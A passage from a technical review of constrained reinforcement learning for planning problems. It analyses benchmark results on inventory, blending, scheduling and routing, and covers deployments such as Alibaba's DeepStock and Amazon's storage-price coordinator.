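Applying the planning suite's pass mark to the robot tasks, with PPO's reward in place of the unknown optimum, gives a rough comparison. Across OmniSafe's eight navigation tasks and the four algorithms, only one of the 32 combinations passes, TRPOLag on the easier Point task. In the planning suite, the same algorithms passed in at least 7 of the 40 combinations where the solver's optimum is available.

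The test is biased against the robot tasks, because a PPO policy can drive straight through the hazards, while a safe policy may have to take a longer route. Still, these figures don't support the idea that planning problems are harder in general. Both suites contain easy and hard tasks, and the speed-limit tasks are among the easier robot tasks.

The rankings on the navigation tasks also resemble those in the planning suite. Among these four algorithms, TRPOLag had the highest reward on five of the eight navigation tasks, and P3O had the lowest on seven. But P3O did much better in Tomilin and colleagues' robot tests, where the algorithms trained for 500 million steps, so its low rank here may partly reflect short training.

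### Inventory limits that hardly matter

In the inventory environment, all eight algorithms finished with a constraint cost of zero, including SACLag, which lost 14,387. Since even a policy that bad broke no limits, the limits probably had little influence on the result.

This is partly because of how the environment sets orders. For each route, the policy outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the environment scales to an order between zero and the route's capacity, so no order can exceed that capacity. On a route with a capacity of 100 units, an output of 0 means an order of 50, and an output of 1 means 100. During training, the algorithms also had almost no violations of the limits on stock and backlog.

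So constraints probably don't explain the best algorithm's 33 per cent shortfall. The algorithms had trouble with ordinary inventory control, even though the two-number (r,Q) rule comes within 3 per cent of the optimum on the same problem. The same may be true of grid storage, where six of the eight algorithms had constraint costs close to zero, but five of those six spent at least 67 per cent more than the optimum. Ramanujam and colleagues suggested in the first version of their paper that poorly tuned cost parameters might explain the gap.

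### Closing a pipe with a continuous number

In the blending problem, six of the eight algorithms earned rewards below 0.1, compared with an optimum of 1,800. Ramanujam and colleagues infer from these near-zero rewards that the policies learned to take no action. But these policies still had costs of at least 180, and during training several of them increasingly violated the rule against filling and emptying a blender at the same time.

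The way actions are encoded may explain both results. The policy sets the flow through each pipe with a number between −1 and 1, and only values at the very bottom of that range close the pipe. If the flows into and out of the same blender would both exceed a small tolerance, the environment adds a fixed cost. By default, it also cancels the outflow, so no product leaves that blender.

Suppose three pipes lead into a blender, and a policy that is still exploring closes each with probability 0.1. The blender can deliver product only when all three are closed, which happens in one period out of 1,000. If the policy instead had a separate open/closed choice for each pipe and chose at random, all three would be closed in one period out of eight. The blending rule is the same in both cases, but successful deliveries would occur 125 times as often in the second.

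A policy that hardly ever delivers anything has no reason to buy raw materials, so it would learn to stop buying them. It could still incur costs, because the printed equations check the requested flows between blenders before checking whether there is any liquid to move. This is an inference from the equations and the results, and it can't be the whole explanation, because four of the five algorithms still earned less than 0.3 in a blending variant from the paper's first version that left infeasible flows uncorrected. That variant did, however, keep the fixed cost for each small flow.

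Similarly, in expansion planning, a power line counts as built as soon as the policy sends more than a negligible amount of power through it. The policy leaves a line unbuilt only if its output for that line falls in a narrow band around zero. Five regions have ten possible lines, so a policy that explores at random will tend to build, and pay for, nearly all of them in the first period.

The first version of the paper also tested expansion planning without any lines. According to its text, the best algorithm was still about 11 per cent short of the optimum, so simplifying the problem hardly helped. But the results table gives an optimum of −330 and rewards of −333 for CPO and TRPOLag, both with zero cost. Their shortfall is therefore 0.9 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when the problem includes lines. If the table is right, removing the lines made the problem almost trivial. The test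 doesn't show whether the difficulty came from the awkward encoding or the real interaction between regions, because removing the lines removed both.

### A cost of exactly 71

Four algorithms had a cost of 71 in the resource task network, and the same cost appeared three times in the state task network. Different algorithms rarely reach exactly the same imperfect result by chance. They may have found similar policies, or 71 may be the lowest cost any policy can reach, because the action formula as printed may not allow a reactor to stay idle.

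All sixteen costs in the two task networks are whole numbers. Most of the cost formula counts violations, but one term measures how far the environment had to change each proposed batch, which would normally give fractions. That term may have had little weight, or the policies may have proposed batches only at the ends of the permitted range. SACLag and SACPID both earned exactly −14.7 in both networks, which suggests they learned nearly the same simple behaviour.

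If 71 is the lowest possible cost, no algorithm could meet the requirement of a cost below 25, so the results on the task networks aren't evidence that safe reinforcement learning can't handle scheduling. The low rewards would still need an explanation, because a minimum cost doesn't prevent a policy from making products that sell.

### Seven minutes of training

CPO, TRPOLag and OnCRPO each trained for about seven minutes on the resource task network, compared with more than four hours on unit commitment. Ramanujam and colleagues describe learning in the task networks as slow and attribute this to the structure of the problem. An algorithm that learns slowly would also end up with a poor policy if it trained only briefly.

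Running time is only a rough guide to the number of training steps, because some simulators are faster than others. In air separation, each round of training used 60 episodes of 168 steps, or about 10,000 steps, and training ran for more than 180 rounds. TRPOLag therefore completed at least 1.8 million steps in about two and a half hours, or a few hundred steps a second. At that speed, seven minutes would be enough for perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 steps. The task network's simulator may be several times faster, but its training probably still used far fewer steps than the ten million in the robot experiments.

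Short training can't explain everything. On-policy algorithms took only about 20 minutes to solve expansion planning, while air separation remained unsolved after several hours.

Air separation may have a separate problem, because its results after training don't match its results during training. CPO was among the best at reducing storage overflows during training, but its cost in the final test was 25,563, the second highest. Many implementations switch off a policy's random exploration for the final test. If these experiments did the same, a policy that depended on randomness to vary production could perform much worse in that test. Late in training, after about 150 rounds, the policies that had learned to avoid overproduction also began to miss deliveries, so they may have needed more time to balance the two.

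### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest experiment, which needs no training, would be to translate the solver's plan for each environment into numbers between −1 and 1 and run it in the simulator. If the plan earns 364 in the task network at zero cost, the encoding can express a good policy and the algorithms failed to find it. If the simulator adds a cost of 71, or if no permitted number leaves a reactor idle, researchers would need to fix the test before using it to evaluate algorithms. They should also run a policy that does nothing and one that acts at random in the same simulator, to check whether the trained policies learned anything more.

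Researchers could test the encoding by giving each batch, pipe and power line a separate yes/no output alongside the quantity, while leaving the simulator's rules unchanged. A large improvement would mean that the continuous numbers had caused much of the difficulty. If the results stayed poor, researchers could keep the new outputs and remove one rule at a time, such as the minimum batch size or the ban on filling and emptying a blender at the same time. If removing a rule improved the results, that would be good evidence for the structural explanation.

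Training PPO on the reward alone would show how much of the difficulty comes from the safety limits. In the inventory environment, PPO would probably do about as badly as the safe algorithms. The blending result would be more informative, because if PPO also earned nothing while the environment corrected its flows, the safe algorithms' failure there could hardly be due to how they handle the cost.

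Training time is also easy to test. Ten million steps on the task networks would take less than half a day at the speed estimated above, and five or more runs with different random seeds would show whether shortfalls of 33 and 36 per cent really differ. Another useful test would be to end a training episode once the policy has used up its cost budget, which the planning suite never does. On the level 2 task where Point drives to a goal, OmniSafe reports that TRPO with this rule earned a reward of 8.6 at a cost of 25, compared with 4.6 at a cost of 26 for TRPOLag. The higher reward is the more interesting result, because the rule itself keeps the cost from going much above 25.

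## Inventory and shared capacity: where learned policies have worked

On the planning suite's inventory problem, every safe learning algorithm earned less than the (r,Q) reorder rule. But since October 2025, a learned policy has controlled reordering for every product that Alibaba stocks and sells itself on Tmall, its online shopping platform. This covers more than a million product-warehouse combinations.

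Tmall's problem is far larger, but several features make it easier to learn. Restocking orders have little effect on customer demand, so records of past demand can serve as a simulator. The simulator is smooth enough to differentiate, and inventory theory provides a good rule to build on. When products also share a machine, learning is easier because any order smaller than a feasible one is also feasible.

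### Replaying past demand

A warehouse manager who ordered 80 units last March can calculate what would have happened with an order of 120, provided that customers would have wanted the same amount either way. Demand is then *exogenous*, meaning the policy's actions don't affect it. A simulator can replay the recorded demand and recalculate only the stock. Recordings are much less useful for a robot, because what it encounters next depends on where it drives.

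Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, developed this approach at Amazon. They also treat prices, purchase costs and delivery times as exogenous. For $N$ independent products and a finite list of $K$ policies, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, replaying history estimates every policy's average reward per product to within

$$R\,T\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}},$$

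where $T$ is the number of periods and $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward in a period. With 250,000 products, a million policies and $\delta=0.05$, the error is at most 0.6 per cent of $RT$. In a general reinforcement learning problem, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The formula assumes that the histories are independent, but a recession lowers demand for thousands of products at once. As a result, 250,000 histories from the same years contain less information than the formula implies.

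Sales records also understate demand whenever a product runs out. Madeka and colleagues correct for this with page views. If a product sold 40 units from 1,000 views while in stock and had another 500 views after it sold out, they apply the same 4 per cent rate to those 500 views, which adds 20 units and brings estimated demand to 60. Without the correction, a policy trained on these records would learn to keep too little stock of the products that sell out most often.

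Replay is inaccurate if orders affect demand. In some of the scenarios that Barati and Hu tested, customers order less after a stock-out, so last year's demand would have been different under another policy. The stock calculation may also contain errors. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) describes such a simulator as combining real demand histories with approximate rules for how stock responds to orders.

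### Training through the simulator

The festival shop from the comparison of solvers shows why a differentiable simulator helps. The shop buys units for 1 and sells them for 5, and demand is either 50 or 150. If it orders 100 units, one more unit would lose 1 when demand is 50 and gain 4 when demand is 150. The average is a gain of 1.5, so the shop should order more.

An algorithm such as PPO has to learn this by trying different orders and comparing noisy results. A differentiable simulator lets the computer calculate the slope directly from each recorded demand. In a simulation of many weeks, the computer traces how today's order affects stock and sales in every later week, and adjusts the network's weights accordingly. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) attributes the method's feasibility to the same two conditions, exogenous history and differentiable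 stock equations.

The method has trouble with fixed charges. If every delivery costs 50 whatever its size, ordering one unit is much more expensive than ordering none. But the gradient at an order of 20 doesn't include the 50, because a slightly smaller order would still incur it. The gradient therefore doesn't reflect what skipping the delivery would save. Yes/no decisions cause the same difficulty, so success in inventory control is weak evidence that the method would work for a plant that must decide whether to start a generator.

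### DeepStock's learned stock target

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy that runs on Tmall. The policy's most important component is a base-stock rule whose target comes from a neural network. If the network sets a target of 500 units, and the warehouse has 180 in stock and 240 on the way, the rule orders 80. A network that outputs the order directly has to learn this subtraction from data, and early in training it may order another 500 units when 420 are already in stock or on the way.

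A second component deals with differences in scale. The network outputs five coefficients, which the program multiplies by recent demand over a short and a long period, forecast demand over a short and a long period, and a constant. For example, a coefficient of 3 on weekly forecast demand gives a target of 30 for a product that sells 10 units a week, and 30,000 for one that sells 10,000. One network can therefore handle both. The full rule is

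$$\text{order}=\max\big\{\mu(I,x)^{\top}f(x)-\mathrm{tot}(I),\ 0\big\},$$

where $I$ is the stock on hand and on order, $\mathrm{tot}(I)$ is its total, $x$ is the other information about the product, $f(x)$ contains the five quantities, and $\mu$ is the network.

Xie and colleagues call these structures regularisations. The network also receives the stock levels as input, so it could in principle learn to cancel the subtraction. The structure steers training towards sensible orders without ruling out other policies.

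They tested the structures with DDPG, PPO and training through a differentiable simulator. In one synthetic problem, DDPG needed 17 trials of different training settings before it beat training through the simulator, and PPO needed 32. With the base-stock structure, which also improved the results of training through the simulator, DDPG needed 11 trials and PPO needed 7. The structure kept stock within a narrower range during training, so the algorithms visited each situation more often and learned the value of an order faster.

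On Alibaba's own data, each trial took about 24 hours, so saving even a few trials matters. Xie and colleagues ran ten trials for each version, training on 90-day histories of 50,000 products, and then tested on 5,000 histories from later months. The training objective gave a one-point reduction in the stock-out rate the same weight as a reduction of about two days of stock. The last column of the table combines the two measures using that weighting. All figures are differences from DDPG with both structures, and positive numbers are worse.

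| Training method | Structure | Stock-out rate, points | Days of stock | Combined, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | None | +10.10 | +6.13 | +26.3 |
| DDPG | Base-stock | +6.03 | +6.46 | +18.5 |
| DDPG | Coefficients | +4.41 | −0.41 | +8.4 |
| Differentiable simulator | None | +2.10 | −1.25 | +3.0 |
| Differentiable simulator | Base-stock | +2.18 | −2.81 | +1.6 |
| Differentiable simulator | Coefficients | +1.74 | +3.80 | +7.3 |
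| Differentiable simulator | Both | +1.91 | +0.23 | +4.1 |

The structure matters far more for DDPG than for the differentiable simulator, which did nearly as well without it. DDPG's final lead of 1.6 days is small for a single round of tuning, so these results are better evidence for the structure than for DDPG. Alibaba's deployment of DDPG is still notable because DDPGLag, the version with a Lagrange multiplier, failed in every environment of the planning suite.

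### Results on Tmall and at other retailers

Alibaba had used reinforcement learning for some products since 2020, but that approach needed a separate model for each group of similar products and a dedicated team of scientists. The new policy uses one model for all products.

In July 2024 Alibaba tried the policy on 10 per cent of its imported products. Compared with the change in the other 90 per cent, the stock-out rate fell by 0.83 per cent and the average time in stock fell by 9.53 days. But Alibaba had picked products with serious inventory problems, and some of them would probably have improved anyway.

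The wider rollout in April 2025 gives a more realistic estimate. It covered all imported products and 87 per cent of domestic ones. Xie and colleagues compared the actual results with a simulation of the previous policies under the same delivery delays. Time in stock fell by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no clear difference in stock-outs. Among domestic products, it fell by 4.04 days for the fastest sellers and 0.64 days for the slowest. The old domestic policies were simpler, which explains part of the larger gain for domestic products.

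Alibaba estimates that this reduced an inventory of 5 billion yuan by 350 million, or 7 per cent, and saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. In July and August 2025, imported products spent 20 per cent less time in stock than a year earlier, but that comparison doesn't control for other changes.

Earlier deployments reported larger percentage gains. Helm and colleagues cite a 12 per cent reduction in inventory at Amazon without lost revenue, and a 40 per cent reduction in expense at JD.com, another Chinese retailer. The percentages aren't comparable, because each company started from a different policy and measured something different.

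JD.com's network learns to predict the best orders in hindsight, which is closer to imitation than to trial and error. Madeka and colleagues object that hindsight hides the effect of uncertainty. At the festival shop, the best orders in hindsight are 50 and 150. A network that learned their average would order 100, although ordering 150 is more profitable.

Amazon probably has the strongest evidence that learned policies can beat established ones in live operation. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues, 2024) reports that learned policies were more profitable than sophisticated base-stock policies in a series of large A/B tests at the company. None of those policies had to respect a shared capacity limit, and DeepStock's model has no such limit either. Each product's order is a separate decision, which is a large part of why one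 network can handle a million products.

### Charging products for space

When products share a warehouse, an order for one leaves less room for the others. Eisenach and colleagues handle this by setting an internal price for storage. Suppose a warehouse has room for 100 units, its products would need room for 120 next week, and each euro on the weekly price reduces that total by 10 units. A price of 2 euros brings the expected total down to 100. Nobody pays the price, but the ordering policy takes it into account, so it first cuts back on products that earn little for the space they use.

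This is the Lagrangian method with a separate multiplier for every week. The multipliers are hard to set because they must be chosen in advance, since goods ordered today may arrive in a month. The usual approach simulates future demand and searches for multipliers that keep the expected stock within the limit. But a learned policy also uses many other features, such as prices and customer visits, and the simulation would have to predict all of them.

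Eisenach and colleagues instead train a second network, the *neural coordinator*, to predict the storage prices directly. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a possible history of storage limits.
2. Run the ordering policy with the coordinator's current prices.
3. For each week of that run, use the recorded future to find the prices that would have kept stock within the limit.
4. Train the coordinator to predict those prices from what was known at the time.

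The repetition matters because new prices lead to new stock levels, which the coordinator may not have seen before.

Amazon has only one real history of its storage limits, so the first step generates artificial histories with sudden jumps, like those that occur when a building opens or closes. The table shows results for 250,000 products from May 2022 to May 2023, averaged over 100 such histories. A week counts as tight if at least one of the two policies without prices would have filled more than 90 per cent of the space.

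| Ordering policy | Storage prices | Average violation | Weeks over by more than 10% | Same, among tight weeks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | None | 31.4% | 42.2% | – | 102.1 |
| Learned | Neural coordinator | 2.4% | 10.7% | 20.1% | 100.7 |
| Base-stock | None | 26.5% | 38.7% | – | 100.0 |
| Base-stock | Simulated demand | 5.3% | 17.6% | 33.1% | 99.1 |

The coordinator kept closer to the limits than the standard method and lost only 1.4 points of reward. Even so, the learned policy exceeded the limit by more than 10 per cent in a fifth of the tight weeks. Eisenach and colleagues say many of the artificial limits are much tighter than a real retailer would face, because the retailer would build more space.

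The prices limit only the expected stock. If customers buy 8 units fewer than forecast, the warehouse in the example has to hold 108 units. With 250,000 products, random differences between products mostly cancel out, as they did across Arizona's thousands of miles of road. The remaining violations therefore probably come from forecast errors shared by many products and from sudden drops in capacity. A higher price can stop new orders, but goods that have already arrived leave only when they are sold.

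A retailer could guarantee that it stays within the limit by keeping its total inventory, including orders not yet delivered, below the lowest capacity expected before the deliveries arrive. This would work even if nothing sold, but it would usually leave much of the warehouse empty. A strict limit makes more sense than prices unless the company can rent extra space for a week.

### Feasible production plans from a neural network

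Helm and colleagues study factories where a plan that exceeds capacity is physically impossible to carry out. A factory can't make five pumps from four gearboxes, and a machine with 18 hours available can't run for 19. Their policy turns a neural network's output into a feasible plan of whole units.

The network sets an echelon base-stock target for each item, much as DeepStock does for each product, and the policy proposes making enough to reach it. A quadratic program then finds the production plan that fits the available machines and components and is closest to all the proposals, without yet requiring whole units. This projection gives more weight to deviations for low-demand items, so that high-demand items don't crowd them out.

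The third step, the *integer mapping*, produces whole units, and how it rounds matters because it can waste capacity. For example, if two items share two units of capacity and the proposals are 2.4 and 1.6, the projection reduces both by 1, to 1.4 and 0.6. Rounding down then gives (1, 0), which wastes half the capacity.

The integer mapping starts from (1, 0) and scores each item by how much closer one more unit would bring the plan to the original proposals, minus the value of the capacity used, which comes from the projection's dual prices. The second item scores higher, so the plan becomes (1, 1). The procedure then stops because another unit of the first item would exceed capacity.

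Always rounding down could produce (1, 1) only if the projection landed exactly on that point, which almost never happens. Helm and colleagues prove that their mapping can reach every feasible whole-unit plan from a range of proposals wide enough for a network to find.

### How a shortage teaches earlier decisions

Training runs the whole policy in a differentiable simulator. The integer mapping has no useful gradient, because a slightly larger proposal usually rounds to the same plan. Training therefore computes gradients as if the mapping left its input unchanged. This introduces some error into the gradients, but the simulated factory still makes whole units.

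Projection has the weakness that Markgraf and colleagues described, since proposing more pumps has no effect when only four gearboxes are available. In this factory, the lost information can reappear through the gearbox stock. One more gearbox would allow one more pump, so the projection's slope with respect to that stock is 1. The simulator links the stock to an earlier decision, so the policy can learn to make more gearboxes the month before. A limit on machine hours gives no such signal, because no earlier decision could have raised that limit.

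### Results from three items to forty

Helm and colleagues first tested the policy on 24 versions of a three-item network small enough for them to calculate the optimal policy exactly. The learned policy had an average optimality gap of 1.0 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent for the best base-stock rule with fixed targets. It beat that rule in 20 of the 24 versions. For a network this small, the exact solution is still the better choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) also finds that exact dynamic programming generally matches or beats reinforcement learning wherever it can be computed.

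On larger networks, learned policies are compared with tuned base-stock rules and stochastic programming. The table gives the average cost per period for selected cases. The ten- and forty-item cases all have highly variable demand.

| Network | Learned policy | Tuned base-stock | Stochastic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, machines 50% busy | 367 | 370 | 399 |
| 10 items, machines 90% busy | 503 | 558 | 542 |
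| 40 items, the largest saving | 2,930 | 3,458 | Not run |
| ASML, normal capacity | 275.4 | 278.0 | 286.6 |
| ASML, one unit less of each resource | 294.3 | 299.6 | 301.5 |

The largest saving over the base-stock rule was 9.9 per cent with ten items and 15.3 per cent with forty. Across the 20 versions of the forty-item network, the average saving was between 3 and 4 per cent, and the base-stock rule was better in three versions and tied in two. The base-stock rule did best when demand was steady and the machines that make finished products had plenty of spare time.

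On the ASML problem, the learned policy saves 0.9 per cent over the base-stock rule with normal capacity, 1.8 per cent with one unit less of each resource, and 3.1 per cent with two units less. With normal capacity, it spends less than the base-stock rule on holding stock (204.2 against 211.4) but more on late deliveries (71.2 against 66.6). That is a good trade if the penalty for lateness is right, though a chip maker waiting for a machine might set it higher. When Helm and colleagues roughly doubled the penalty and retrained the policy, it still saved 1.3 per cent.

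The learned policy's largest practical advantage is speed. On the ASML problem, it trained in about three hours, and testing it then took roughly a ten-thousandth of the 11 processor days that stochastic programming needed. For a network with 100 items, one decision takes less than five milliseconds.

### What happens without each part

Helm and colleagues removed one part of the policy at a time on the four versions of the ASML problem. Training failed completely when it ignored the projection's slope, because the gradient was computed as if a larger proposal always increased production, even at full capacity.

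Replacing the integer mapping with rounding down raised costs by 12 to 16 per cent in the three versions with normal capacity. The increase was 36 per cent with one fewer unit of each resource and 78 per cent with two fewer. Wasting a unit of machine time does little harm when the machine is often idle, but a great deal when capacity is scarce.

The most important result for the case for learned policies is that the network worked well as an improvement to a good rule but was a poor replacement for one. Removing the base-stock target, so that the network proposed production quantities directly, raised costs by 4.6 to 10.1 per cent. The policy then did worse than both the tuned base-stock rule and stochastic programming in all four versions, with a cost of 288.1 under normal capacity.

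### Leaving the limits to training

Two other studies rely on training to keep the policy within its limits. *Distributional Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Supply Chain Optimization* (Sabal Bermúdez, del Rio Chanona and Tsay, 2023) removes the step in or-gym's supply chain that trims orders to the available capacity and stock. It instead trains the policy to break at most 15 of these limits per run.

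The DCPO method extends CPO with networks that predict a range of possible rewards and costs instead of a single average. If the policy is probably within budget, DCPO makes the next update more cautious. For example, with a predicted cost of 12 and a budget of 15, the policy has 3 points to spare. DCPO can scale both numbers down by up to 15 per cent, which reduces the margin to as little as 2.55.

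The table converts their published averages over ten training runs back into original units. Later rewards and violations count for slightly less.

| Method | Reward | Limits broken per run |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 700 | 37 |
| CPO | 494 | 18 |
| DCPO | 330 | 14 |
| Saute, remaining budget added to the state | 259 | 11 |

CPO exceeded the budget in every test run. DCPO met it on average but not in every run, and its results varied much less between training runs than CPO's. But a policy that meets the budget still breaks about 14 limits per run, and each violation counts the same whether an order exceeds capacity by 1 unit or 100.

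In or-gym's original version, where the simulator trims the orders, the simple rules earned at least 361. The two versions may differ in other settings, but DCPO seems to have earned less than a simple rule while breaking limits that trimming would have enforced automatically. TRPO's 700 presumably depends on goods the suppliers couldn't have delivered.

Some limits apply only in certain situations. During an epidemic, a health authority might decide that if one district receives more than a set amount of medical supplies, another must receive a minimum. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study such if-then rules in *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning*. A policy can satisfy this rule either by keeping the first district at or below its threshold or by giving the second its minimum.

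The two ways may have nothing in common, so a policy that improves in small steps can get stuck between them. Zhang and colleagues penalise only one at a time, chosen at random, favouring the one closer to being satisfied. If the current penalty weights are 1 and 4, training works on the first with probability 0.8 and on the second with probability 0.2. Always choosing the first could trap the policy if it turned out to be impossible to satisfy.

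Tests of the method simulated medical supplies in Beijing and pesticide spraying in Saskatchewan, with ten training runs for each task. For single if-then rules and for rules that put adequate supply ahead of equal shares, the average violation was zero in three of the four tasks and 0.01 in the other. When both adequate supply and equal shares were compulsory, the average violation was 37.2 in Beijing and 4.3 in Saskatchewan, although meeting both requirements may be impossible in some of those cases.

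These figures measure the size of the violations, not how often they happened. The limits also apply to the average amount each region receives, so a violation of zero doesn't guarantee that a district gets enough supplies in every epidemic.

### Testing the gains under tighter limits

In the ASML results, the learned policy's lead over the base-stock rule grows as capacity gets tighter, but its lead over stochastic programming shrinks from 3.9 to 2.4 per cent. In the version with two fewer units of each resource, Helm and colleagues compared the learned policy only with the base-stock rule. Running stochastic programming on that version would show whether it catches up with the learned policy.

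The forty-item networks need the same comparison because they showed the largest saving but have no solver result. The full test of 1,000 simulated runs would be slow, but 100 runs would take at most about ten processor days, or half a day on 20 processors, and should be enough to detect a difference close to 15 per cent.

Changing the capacity after training would be a harder test. The projection would keep every plan feasible once somebody entered the new limit, but the targets would still come from a network trained for the old one. A solver would use the new limit immediately. Researchers could cut one machine's capacity by a tenth halfway through a run and compare the old network, a retrained network and the solver.

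For a retailer, the best evidence would be a live test in warehouses that are nearly full. Alibaba has about 20 main warehouses on Tmall and could randomly assign half of them to a learned policy with storage prices. Each warehouse would have to use a single policy, because if two policies shared a building, one could look better by taking space from the other. The results should include the share of days over the storage limit, the largest excess, stock-outs, and time in stock.

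The limits in Helm and colleagues' factories are also easy to satisfy, because making less never breaks one and making nothing is always allowed. With a minimum batch size, shrinking an order could break a limit, so the policy would also have to decide whether to run a machine at all. Adding minimum batches to the ten-item network, one machine at a time, would show how much of the 9.9 per cent saving depends on being able to shrink any order.

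## Scheduling and routing with deadlines: where feasibility is the hard part

The learned policies that did well in warehouses and factories could always stay within their limits by ordering or making less. Schedulers and delivery drivers can't do less, because every job has to be finished and every customer visited. The important question is then whether a decision that breaks no rule now can make the rest of the plan impossible.

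In the standard job shop, a job can always wait for its machine, so any sequence of permitted decisions ends in a valid schedule, and a bad sequence only takes longer. With strict deadlines or delivery windows, a single permitted step can leave no valid way to finish, as in the three-week factory example.

Suppose a van leaves its depot at hour 0 to visit customers A and B, and every trip takes 4 hours. B closes at hour 6 and A at hour 10. If the van goes to B first, it arrives at hour 4 and reaches A at hour 8, in time for both. If it goes to A first, it can't reach B until hour 8, after B closes. An action mask that checks only the next trip allows both choices at the start, because the van would reach either customer in time. If the van chooses A, the mask blocks B at hour 4, and the van has no customer left that it is allowed to visit.

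### The job shop as a decision problem

A job shop has several machines and jobs. Each job is a series of operations in a fixed order, each on a particular machine, and a machine can do only one operation at a time. The usual aim is to minimise the *makespan*, the time at which the last operation finishes. In a *flexible* job shop, an operation can be done on any of several machines, so the policy also chooses the machine.

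Suppose a workshop has one cutting machine and one painting machine. Job 1 needs 1 hour of cutting and then 5 of painting. Job 2 needs 4 hours of cutting and then 1 of painting. Cutting either job first gives a valid schedule. If the workshop cuts job 1 first, it can start painting at hour 1, and the makespan is 7 hours. If it cuts job 2 first, it can't start painting job 1 until hour 5, and the makespan is 10 hours.

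*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) defines the state as the progress of the schedule so far, and an action as assigning an available operation to a free machine. The mask removes busy machines and operations whose predecessors haven't finished. The reward is minus the increase in the makespan of the partial schedule. In the better schedule above, cutting job 1 earns −1 and painting it earns −5. Cutting job 2 earns 0, because it finishes before the painting of job 1 does, and painting job 2 earns −1. The rewards add up to −7, the negative of the makespan.

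In the standard job shop with an action mask, even random choices among the permitted actions produce a valid schedule, so the problem tests only the schedule's quality.

A single deadline changes this. If job 2 has to be ready by hour 5, the workshop must cut it first, because cutting job 1 first delays job 2 until at least hour 6. A one-step mask still allows the workshop to cut job 1 first.

### Learned policies and dispatching rules

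Many workshops use a *dispatching rule*, which picks the next operation whenever a machine becomes free. One rule picks the job that arrived first, another the job with the shortest next operation, and a third the job with the most work remaining. These rules need no training and run almost instantly.

*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) trains a masked PPO policy for workshops whose machines break down at random. The simulator draws failure times from a Weibull distribution, which can represent machines that fail more often as they age. An interrupted operation resumes after the repair, and the mask stops the policy from starting work on a broken machine.

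Across eight workshop sizes, the policy's makespan was on average 1.1 per cent shorter than the average makespan of twelve dispatching rules. This is a weak comparison, because a planner would use a good rule rather than an average one. The table shows makespans for some of these sizes.

| Jobs × machines | Average of the rules | Best single rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 1,580 | 1,562 | 1,545 |
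| 20 × 20 | 2,140 | 2,115 | 2,114 |
| 50 × 15 | 3,659 | 3,575 | 3,627 |
| 50 × 20 | 3,693 | 3,677 | 3,651 |
| 100 × 20 | 6,321 | 6,268 | 6,297 |

The policy beat every rule on six of the eight sizes, but several rules beat it on the other two. Its lead over the best rule was never more than 26 time steps, and Lassoued and colleagues report a 95 per cent confidence interval of around 27. All the methods faced the same 100 sets of breakdowns, so comparing them run by run might give a clearer answer. Picking the best rule for each size after seeing the results is also a little unfair to the policy. A planner who had to use one rule for all eight sizes could still have come within 0.7 per cent of the policy.

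When jobs also arrived at random, the policy did about 2 per cent better than the rules, but those workshops had at most nine jobs and four machines.

A policy can also choose a rule instead of an operation. In *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems*, Lassoued, Gobachew and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that picks a dispatching rule, follows it for five decisions, and then picks again. An engineer can see which rule the policy is following. They tested it without breakdowns on eight problems from Taillard's standard benchmark. Its average makespan was 1.6 per cent shorter than that of the best rule for each problem, and no rule produced a shorter schedule on any of them. When the policy picked a new rule at every decision, it did slightly worse than the best fixed rules, probably because the reward arrives only at the end and it is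 hard to learn which of several hundred choices shortened the schedule.

Real workshops have constraints that the standard problem leaves out. Hoss, Schelling and Klarmann (2025), in *A Production Scheduling Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Real-World Constraints*, released JobShopLab, a simulator with transport vehicles, limited buffers, setup times, breakdowns and variable processing times. Decisions that are valid on their own can conflict when combined, and the simulator then rejects them with an error. A PPO policy trained in JobShopLab produced schedules that finished sooner than those from two dispatching rules, on standard problems and on problems with limited transport and buffers. Hoss and colleagues did not compare it with a solver, because they consider exact methods too slow for large, complex problems.

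Limited buffers can take away the job shop's guarantee that every job can eventually be finished. Suppose two machines each hold a part that needs the other machine next. Without free buffer space, neither part can move. Unlike a breakdown, which only delays the work, this deadlock stops it, and a mask that checks only the next step could let a policy reach it.

### Learning from random schedules

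Random decisions always produce a complete schedule, so random schedules can serve as training data. Van Remmerden and colleagues generated 100 of them for each of 500 small problems. They then used *offline* reinforcement learning, which means they trained a policy on these schedules alone, without letting it try decisions in a simulator.

The main danger is that the critic overestimates actions that don't appear in the records. Suppose the records show that two machines were slow at an operation and contain nothing about a third. The critic may then rate the third machine highest, even if it is the slowest. To prevent this, training adds a penalty that lowers the estimates for actions missing from the records.

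Van Remmerden and colleagues trained a policy for flexible job shops on random schedules, and its makespan was on average 10.7 per cent above the reference solutions. When they trained it on much better schedules from a genetic algorithm, the gap was 13.1 per cent. The random schedules contained more than twice as many different combinations of state and action. They include the results of bad decisions as well as good ones, and the reward at each step helps the policy learn the difference.

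The method's training was unstable on problems with 20 jobs and 10 machines, where the policy can have up to 200 options at once. This may not matter much in practice, because a policy trained on 10 jobs and 5 machines still worked well on problems with 40 jobs and 10 machines.

A more important limit is that random data helped only when every schedule ran to the end. Van Remmerden and colleagues tested this by cutting the recorded schedules short, with a 10 per cent chance of stopping at each step. The gap rose from 11.6 to 39.1 per cent, and random schedules went from the best training data to the worst. With strict deadlines, random decisions would often reach a dead end early, so the approach probably wouldn't carry over.

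### Constraint-programming solvers

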